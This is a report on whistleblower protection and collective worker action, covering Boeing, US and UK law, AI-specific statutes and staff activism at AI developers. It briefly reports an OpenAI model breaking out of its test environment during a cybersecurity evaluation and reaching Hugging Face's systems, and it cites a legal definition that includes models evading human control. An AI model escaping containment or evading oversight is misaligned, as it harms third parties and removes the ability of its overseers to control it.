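| Arrangement | Who reviews reports | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speak Up | Boeing | Running, with nearly four times as many reports in 2025 as in 2023 |
| SPEEA's proposal of January 2024 | Boeing, SPEEA and the FAA | No sign that Boeing agreed to it |
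| Machinists' committee | Boeing, IAM 751 and the FAA | Announced in May 2024, results unclear |
| August 2026 offer to SPEEA | Boeing and SPEEA | Unclear whether the ratified contract includes it |

More than two and a half years after SPEEA made its proposal, Boeing's engineers had at most a committee without the FAA. The union's ability to strike helped it win better pay within weeks of the August vote, but it has not publicly used that leverage to insist on a seat for the FAA.

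### The non-union plant in South Carolina

Boeing assembles the 787 in North Charleston, South Carolina, where its production workers have no union. In 2017 they voted nearly three to one against joining the machinists' union. SPEEA alleges that Boeing moved 787 work there to attack the union. If unions make it easier to raise safety concerns, workers in North Charleston should find it harder than workers in Washington state do.

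Some evidence suggests that workers at Boeing's Charleston plant had difficulty raising safety concerns. John Barnett, a former quality manager there, said that managers had pressed staff to overlook defects and had retaliated against him for objecting, which Boeing denied. But a union might not have been able to represent him even in Washington, because he was a manager. The expert panel found that delegates outside Boeing's two main Washington sites felt less supported, and attributed this to physical distance. That finding covers several sites and isn't specific to Charleston. The panel also named Charleston among the sites where understanding of safety culture varied, but it didn't rank them.

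The clearest difference is that machinists in Washington have a union representative on a committee that reviews safety reports, while production workers in Charleston have no union to appoint one. That doesn't show that the Charleston workers' concerns go unheard, or that their aircraft are less safe. The 737 with the faulty door plug left the unionised Renton factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

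A fairer comparison would use the years before 2021, when Boeing was building the 787 both in Charleston and at its unionised plant in Everett, near Seattle. Because both plants made the same model, comparing Boeing's records of defects and of who reported them would avoid differences between aircraft types. The plants still differed in experience, because Everett had been building airliners for more than 40 years when Charleston opened its assembly line.

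## What the law protects when workers speak alone or together

Two kinds of law protect workers who warn of danger. Whistleblower law protects disclosures, so a worker's claim depends on what they disclosed and to whom. A claim under labour law, which protects workers acting together, depends on whether colleagues took part and what they wanted. Both kinds of law matter a great deal in the United States, because employers in almost every state can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

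### Acting together in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. On a freezing day in January 1959, the furnace failed at Washington Aluminum's machine shop in Baltimore, and seven workers walked out. They had no union, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected them, although they had made no specific demand before leaving and the company was already trying to repair the furnace. The Court also held that this protection didn't depend on whether walking out was reasonable.

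The National Labor Relations Act usually does not protect a worker who acts alone. Kenneth Prill, who had no union, refused to drive a truck with bad brakes and reported it to state inspectors. His employer, Meyers Industries, fired him. In 1984 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that he had acted only for himself, even though he had heard another driver complain about the same brakes. James Brown, a driver at City Disposal Systems, also lost his job after refusing to drive a truck because of its brakes, but his union's contract said that drivers need not take out unsafe vehicles. Also in 1984, the Supreme Court held that a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a collective contract is engaged in concerted activity, even when acting alone.

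Workers without a contract can improve their legal position by talking to colleagues before raising a concern. The Board also protects an individual who is trying to start group action, or who brings management a complaint the group already shares. Other laws protect some people who complain alone. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers individual complaints about workplace hazards, but the worker has only 30 days to file a retaliation claim.

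Supervisors and managers have no right to concerted activity. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947 because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who exercise authority for them, and the courts have excluded managers for similar reasons. Anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or assign work to others is a supervisor, whatever their job title, but a highly paid engineer who only does her own technical work is not. Ed Pierson, who urged Boeing to stop its 737 line, would have been outside the Act as a senior manager. The Act also excludes independent contractors.

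Union members can have less freedom to walk out than the Washington Aluminum workers had, because most American union contracts ban strikes while they are in force. The law makes an exception for abnormally dangerous conditions, but the Supreme Court ruled in the Gateway Coal case of 1974 that a union needs objective evidence of the danger and that an honest fear isn't enough. The miners in that case had refused to work with foremen who had falsified airflow records.

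### Warnings about danger to the public

"Mutual aid or protection" refers to employees' interests as employees, so workers who raise concerns about other people's safety may not be protected. In 2004 the Board ruled that the Act did not protect nurses at Waters of Orchard Park, a nursing home, who had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The nurses worked in the same heat as the residents, but the Board found that they had called because they were worried about the residents, not about their own working conditions.

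Workers can also lose protection by attacking the employer's product. In 1949, during a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that mocked its programmes and didn't mention the dispute. The station's owner, Jefferson Standard, fired those it held responsible. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals in 1953, ruling that the technicians had been disloyal.

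A federal appeals court applied the same rule to a health warning in 2017. To press for paid sick leave, workers at Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minneapolis put up posters of two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one. Unlike the leaflets in Charlotte, the posters explained the dispute. The Board sided with the workers, but the court ruled that the franchise owner could fire six of them.

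A group that wants to warn the public is therefore safer if it also complains about its own working conditions and keeps its criticism of the product accurate and restrained. The law encourages workers to present a public danger as a workplace grievance, which is awkward because managers may already suspect a union of using safety as a bargaining tool.

Winning a case may not help quickly either. For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases. It can order reinstatement and back pay but can't fine the employer.

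### Protected disclosures in Britain

Britain has no general right to concerted activity, but it gives much more protection to an individual who warns about danger to the public. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker makes a qualifying disclosure by giving information that he or she reasonably believes tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and reasonably believes it is in the public interest to disclose. These include past, present or likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The danger needn't be illegal, and the person at risk needn't work for the company. Managers and many contractors have the same protection as other staff.

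The word "likely" could be a problem for a worker who warns of an improbable but enormous disaster. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about a related part of the Act, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of mass deaths can't say the deaths are likely. She could argue that a 5 per cent chance already endangers people. That seems the better reading, but she would need a tribunal to accept it.

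Workers qualify for protection most easily by telling their employer. A worker who goes to a regulator on the government's list must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. The test for going to a newspaper is much stricter. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, the worker must also have already told the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

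Section 43J of the Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. It applies to non-disparagement clauses, including those in settlements that people sign when they leave. A clause is void only to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure, so it still binds a former employee who gives an interview that doesn't meet the Act's conditions for disclosures to the press. She has to guess whether the interview will meet them, because a tribunal decides that only after she has given it.

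Telling a union about a concern counts as a protected disclosure if the employer's whistleblowing procedure names the union as somewhere to take concerns, or if the worker is getting legal advice from the union's lawyer. Otherwise, the worker has to meet the same strict test as for telling a newspaper. A separate law forbids employers to punish members for using their union's services. This protects a member who asks a representative for help, but it may not protect one who hands over confidential documents. A union that wants to be a safe channel should therefore first get itself named in the employer's procedure.

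British employees can also take appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef left after refusing to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. An appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the public, so he had better protection than the Jimmy John's workers.

A British union has legal immunity for a strike only when the dispute is wholly or mainly about things such as pay, dismissals and working conditions. A strike to stop the release of a dangerous product would probably not qualify, and the employer could ask a court to forbid it.

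### The European directive and the AI Act

A 2019 European Union directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, transport and nuclear safety. Breaches include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking the rule, which helps with new dangers, but only where a relevant rule exists. The directive covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel and should normally respond to the person who reported within three months of acknowledging the report.

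The directive preserves national rules that let workers consult their union, and its preamble calls for union representatives to be protected both when they report something themselves and when they advise or support someone else. But the union isn't one of the directive's reporting channels. Reports should go to the employer or a public authority, or in some circumstances to the public.

Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who thinks the company is ignoring such a risk can report it as a breach of law. The EU's AI Office has taken anonymous reports through its online tool since November 2025.

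### How often whistleblowers win

American whistleblowers seldom win retaliation cases. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed American companies who report fraud. OSHA, which investigates these claims, found for the worker in 3.6 per cent of cases. Workers who appealed to an administrative law judge won 6.5 per cent of the time.

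The Act's burden of proof is generous to workers. A worker has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then produce strong evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. But many claims were never judged by this standard, because the worker had missed the 90-day deadline, worked for a subsidiary, or had reported something that officials thought the Act didn't cover.

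These rates leave out settlements. GAO reported in 2009 that about a fifth of the whistleblower cases OSHA closed in the 2007 financial year ended in the worker's favour, nearly always through a settlement. OSHA's later annual figures are broadly similar, with formal findings for the worker still in the low single digits. Some claimants who lost had weak cases, and some settlements are small, so none of these figures shows what share of wrongly punished workers got justice.

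Even a strong case can take more than a decade. The bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray in 2012, and a jury found in 2017 that it had retaliated against him. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Murray, holding that whistleblowers don't have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate. The next year an appeals court threw out the verdict again because of the wording of a jury instruction. Few individuals can pay for a lawsuit that long, but a large union often can.

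There is little direct evidence on whether a union's support improves a whistleblower's chances, and Moberly's success rates don't separate union members from other workers. The nearest comparison is arbitration under union contracts, which usually allow dismissal only for "just cause" and require the employer to prove it. American arbitrators have typically overturned or reduced roughly half of the dismissals that reach them. Unions drop many weak cases first, and most of these disputes have nothing to do with safety, so the gap between that figure and Moberly's exaggerates the benefit of union support. But the just-cause rule clearly helps, because a dismissed member doesn't have to prove that a safety report was the real reason for the dismissal.

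### AI dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and few laws restrict what an AI developer may build. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that an employee who foresaw this and warned the government might have had no protection. Older industries had the same problem. At Kerr-McGee, most of the well-founded allegations involved no violation.

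California tried to close the gap with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text published by FindLaw, it forbids developers of the largest AI models from punishing "covered employees" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to identify a breach of law.

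Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

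This definition leaves out a lot. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents might not either. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large it is. Employees also have to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened, and the institute worries that this will put people off reporting.

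Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean a few people on a safety team or a large share of the company, and a court may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

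Other employees have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers anyone who reports a breach of law to the authorities, and SB 53 created new legal duties for companies. For example, large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore tell the state that her company has broken its framework, even if she can't safely report the danger itself.

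A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. A worker who sues over retaliation has the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a judge deciding on a temporary order must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue.

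### The federal bill and other states

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone inside the company able to act, and no contract could take away their rights. A worker who won a case would get the job back and twice the lost pay.

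The bill sends claims to the Department of Labor under the same rules as Sarbanes-Oxley claims, so the low success rates Moberly found for those claims are a warning. The six-year time limit that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights applies to lawsuits, which a worker can file only after complaining to the department and waiting 180 days. The rules that the bill adopts allow just 90 days to make that complaint, and some Sarbanes-Oxley claimants lost because they missed this deadline.

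Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November.

Other states have copied California. The table compares their laws with the federal bill and New York's whistleblower law, which covers every industry.

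| Measure | Whom it protects | Dangers it covers without a breach of law | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | In force |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Similar to California | Same thresholds, fewer kinds of incident | Retaliation ban in force since October |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Catastrophic risk, on California's model | Starts January 2027 |
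| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Before Congress |

Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades human control only if the model also carries out a cyberattack or serious crime or helps with a weapon, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis of the bill before it became law. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

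*Public Act 104-0538*, the Illinois General Assembly's AI law, doesn't let workers sue for violations, and its civil penalties don't cover retaliation. But it leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act intact. Since 2025, that Act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and it lets them sue. An Illinois researcher may therefore be better protected under the Whistleblower Act than under the AI law.

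New York's AI safety law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so workers there rely on the general law. In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

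Congress could still override some of these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace state safety rules for the most capable models with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, the bill was waiting for a committee hearing.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists unions or newspapers among those who can receive a protected report. An AI researcher who consults a union before going to the authorities would have to rely on labour law to protect that consultation.

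### The same warning made three ways

Suppose tests suggest that a model due for release next week could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company thinks its filters are good enough, and it has broken no law. Researchers in its San Francisco and London offices think the release could kill thousands of people.

SB 53 protects a researcher in San Francisco whose job is to assess such risks if she reports them to her manager or the state attorney general. A colleague who makes models run faster may have no protection for giving the same warning, even if he saw the same results. If the company has ignored its published safety framework, he can report that instead.

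If five of the San Francisco researchers sign a letter to management, each keeps whatever protection they had under SB 53, but signing doesn't extend it to the others. Federal labour law might protect the whole group. It probably wouldn't protect a letter solely about risks to the public, just as it didn't protect the nurses' call. The five would have a much stronger claim if they also objected to having to approve tests they had no time to run. But if one of them leads the team and assigns its work, she is probably a supervisor, and labour law wouldn't stop the company from firing her for signing. Publishing the letter would risk a charge of disloyalty, and publishing confidential test results would be riskier still.

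A recognised union could negotiate a contract that lets staff refuse to approve unfinished tests. A researcher who invoked that clause alone would be in the same position as the driver at City Disposal, and the company would normally have to prove just cause to dismiss her. The union could also write to the attorney general without naming anyone, and the company couldn't dismiss a union official it didn't employ. But American law generally doesn't require a company to bargain over whether to release a product, and the contract would probably forbid strikes.

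In London, a researcher who emails a safety concern to a manager on his own can be legally protected whatever team he works on, and so can the team's leader. If four colleagues also signed the email, it would add little legal protection, because each person's claim depends on their own disclosure and beliefs, but the company would find it harder to explain punishing all five.

If the London researchers went to a union first, their disclosure would be protected only if the company's procedure named the union, they were getting legal advice, or they met the test for disclosures to the press. A union representative who worked for the company could then report the danger to management as her own disclosure, without naming her colleagues. If management went ahead with the release anyway, the union probably couldn't lawfully call a strike over it.

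## Petitions, open letters and staff pressure at AI developers

Staff at AI developers signed petitions, published open letters and sometimes threatened to leave years before any of their employers had a recognised union. These efforts to change company decisions don't need a ballot, dues or the employer's consent, so staff can organise them in a weekend. But nobody is responsible for checking afterwards whether the company kept its promises.

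### What AI workers protested about

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, studied 25 collective actions involving AI between 2010 and 2020, out of more than 300 they had catalogued across the technology industry. An action counted if at least two workers took part and the cause mattered to people outside the company. The workers included engineers as well as couriers and drivers whose work an algorithm controls.

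They found that workers claimed a say over AI on three grounds, sometimes combining them. The last column shows how many of the 25 actions relied on each ground.

| Ground | What the worker argues | Example | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjection | The system harms me | Uber drivers suing over an algorithm that fired drivers | 11 |
| Product of one's labour | I helped build it, so I should have a say in its use | Microsoft staff opposing a bid for a Pentagon cloud contract | 15 |
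| Proximate knowledge | I work close to it and know how it can go wrong | Researchers opposing a paper on predicting criminality from images | 8 |

In mines and nuclear plants, warnings usually came from people who had seen the hazard up close. AI workers cited this kind of proximate knowledge less often than any other ground. The only action that relied on it alone was the researchers' letter in the table, which was about somebody else's paper. Ten of the 25 actions opposed particular contracts, which management already knew about. The study is therefore better evidence of how workers contest decisions than of whether petitions reveal hidden dangers. It also covers only actions that reached the news, so it would miss a team that quietly persuaded its manager to fix a dangerous model.

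Collective action didn't always protect the people who led it. Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticised its environmental record and handling of Covid-19. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising language models, though Google said she had resigned. Nearly 2,700 people signed a letter demanding that Google account for its treatment of her, but she didn't return.

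### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Google said the work was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. But better analysis could also improve the targeting of drone strikes, and thousands of employees objected.

Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the Pentagon project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures while the letter was still circulating, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list gives 5,000. Staff also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest, according to IPS Journal. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported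 that some resigned. Nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts.

In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. According to Data Center Dynamics, the company promised not to pursue weapons designed mainly to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms.

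On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as the privacy group EPIC recorded in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

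The campaign ended Google's part in Maven, although other companies carried on the work. The concession cost Google fairly little, since reports at the time put the contract's initial value at about $9 million. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, but Google announced a classified deal with the Pentagon the same month.

Google could drop its pledge by editing a web page. If a recognised union had got the same promise into a contract, Google would have needed the union's agreement to drop it before the contract expired. But American employers generally don't have to bargain over what they sell, so a union might never have won that promise.

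### A union without bargaining rights

In January 2021 some Google employees set up a more permanent body, the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. It belongs to the Communications Workers of America, charges members dues, and admits both Alphabet employees and people who work for its contractors. Alphabet does not recognise the union and has no duty to bargain with it.

The Alphabet Workers Union has had its clearest successes with contractors' staff. In 2021 a contractor suspended Shannon Wait, who worked at a Google data centre in South Carolina, after she complained on Facebook about her working conditions. The union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board. Wait got her job back, and a settlement required a notice telling workers that they could discuss their pay and conditions. In 2023 contract workers on YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join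 the union. Google denied being their employer and refused to bargain. The workers lost their jobs the next year when the contract ended.

None of the union's known successes changed how Alphabet tests or releases an AI model. The union has had little help from the rest of the industry, since only 1.3 per cent of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, according to IPS Journal. But unlike the Maven organisers, it has officers and funds that last from one campaign to the next.

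### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors.

About 500 OpenAI employees had signed a letter against the board by Monday morning, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 had signed by the end of the day. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* (2023),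 so they would have lost much less by leaving than most people who quit over a principle. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (2023) reported that OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back. The board held out at first, but Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Altman's supporters think the staff corrected a serious mistake. The directors explained very little, even to senior executives, and seemed ready to let the company fall apart. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board reported in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and didn't arise from concerns about product safety. On this view, the staff knew OpenAI best and prevented its collapse without silencing a safety warning.

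Altman's critics think the staff overrode the only body with the power to restrain him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Some senior staff who signed the letter had doubts about him too. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI (AI that can match people at most kinds of work). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, had said Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button".

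The board may have had good reasons and explained them badly, in which case both sides are partly right. Either way, the signatures of 97 per cent of staff are weaker evidence in Altman's favour than they appear. Most of those who signed hadn't seen what the board had seen, and they signed within about a day while their colleagues watched, so their opinions were hardly independent. Many also owned shares in a company whose value was collapsing.

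OpenAI's staff had enough leverage to reverse a board decision in five days. They used it to help the chief executive escape oversight, whether or not that oversight was wise. A recognised union would probably have come under pressure to do the same, because its members' jobs and savings depended on the company surviving.

### What people could say after leaving OpenAI

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

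OpenAI apologised, removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The Information reported that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments. They said this left staff among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking and whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the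 four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any developer to give his name.

The letter made four requests.

| Request | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for it | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, partly at Google DeepMind |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous internal channels exist, but none is known to include an independent body |
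| Freedom to raise concerns in public, with trade secrets protected | Some staff do so, but few companies promise to protect them |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No major developer is known to have agreed |

Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's British staff found that their contracts forbade them to criticise Google for life. Google said it wouldn't enforce this ban against people who leave, and it dropped the lifelong part for new staff. It left existing contracts unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One employee told The Washington Post that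 if the ban was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* (2026).

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, but its scope is limited. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter, separates confidential information from trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy the system. Confidential information also includes internal discussions, and safety measures that give the company no commercial advantage. A researcher could therefore reveal that managers had ignored a failed test without explaining how to build the model. The signatories also accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists.

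### The reporting policies developers now publish

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, which it replaced with a much longer one in January 2026. Staff can report anonymously through its Integrity Line, and OpenAI (2026) says it can't use the line's technical records to identify them. They may also report to an outside authority without telling the company. The policy still protects trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law allows.

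OpenAI's policy handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. A report of misconduct, which includes deliberately breaking the company's AI safety policies, goes to an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 calendar days of receiving it.

If an employee simply thinks a model is dangerous, the compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior managers, an internal safety group or a board committee. But the review is meant to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. The policy says the review is "not considered a formal investigation" and warns that some employees won't be completely satisfied.

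OceanGate's handling of the Titan submersible might have passed that test, because its chief executive was entitled to decide and had heard the warnings in detail. OpenAI's process could keep a warning from getting lost before it reaches senior managers, but it helps much less when they have heard the warning and disagree.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it judged that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met eight of them. But the policy gave employees no way to appeal and didn't make clear how independent the compliance team was. It also left out the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires.

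AIWI warns staff to get legal advice before they report internally, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most people tell their employer first. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* gives a better reason for caution: OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and they may have valuable payouts to lose.

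Anthropic's first published whistleblowing policy, from December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for general safety suggestions. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies.

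Published whistleblowing policies aren't necessarily better than unpublished ones. Before OpenAI revised its policy, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10 overall, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0, and the three Chinese developers 0.5 or less. Google scored 10 for the range of people it protected but 2 for how easily they could find the policy, while OpenAI scored 3 and 10 on the same measures.

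None of these scores measures what happens to a concern after someone raises it. The US nuclear regulator publishes the number of allegations from each site, but AIWI's *AI Companies* lists no developer that publishes the outcomes of concerns its staff report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether staff use these channels or whether anyone acts on what they say. AI companies have also resisted outside pressure over whistleblowing. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

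### Comparing notes outside the company

Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, offers a version of information escrow. A worker leaves information in an encrypted "digital safe" and can ask for help immediately or have Psst hold the report until somebody else leaves a similar one. Lawyers can then help the workers decide what to do with the information.

Psst's matching of reports suits an AI company where each team sees only part of a problem. One engineer might know that a test failed, and another that the launch date didn't move. But a match may come too late if the model is due out next week. Psst also has no right to an answer from the employer, and it is unclear how many reports it has matched.

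Workers who aren't sure whether something is wrong can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to ask independent experts questions anonymously. They help choose the experts and ask their questions without revealing confidential information. An expert who knows only some of the facts may be wrong, but the service could help someone who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

### The joint letters of 2026

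Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 from Google signed an open letter, "We will not be divided", urging their leaders to refuse too. More than 100 Google AI staff sent a similar demand to the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was working on its own Pentagon contract with the same limits.

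If staff at only one developer win a restriction, the customer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did after Maven. An agreement across companies would make that harder. An American union normally bargains with one employer at a time, so an open letter can cover more of the industry than a union contract would.

A much larger letter followed in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), 1,224 employees of leading developers signed it. The signatories warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to control the results, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress.

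The letter asked only for the means to slow down later, though news reports described it as a call to slow down. That made it easier to sign. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Both companies supported the letter, so it isn't evidence of whether staff could push through a demand that their employers opposed. It may have mattered more to the employees. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the letter, said it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Someone who had worried privately could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors shared at least some of the worry.

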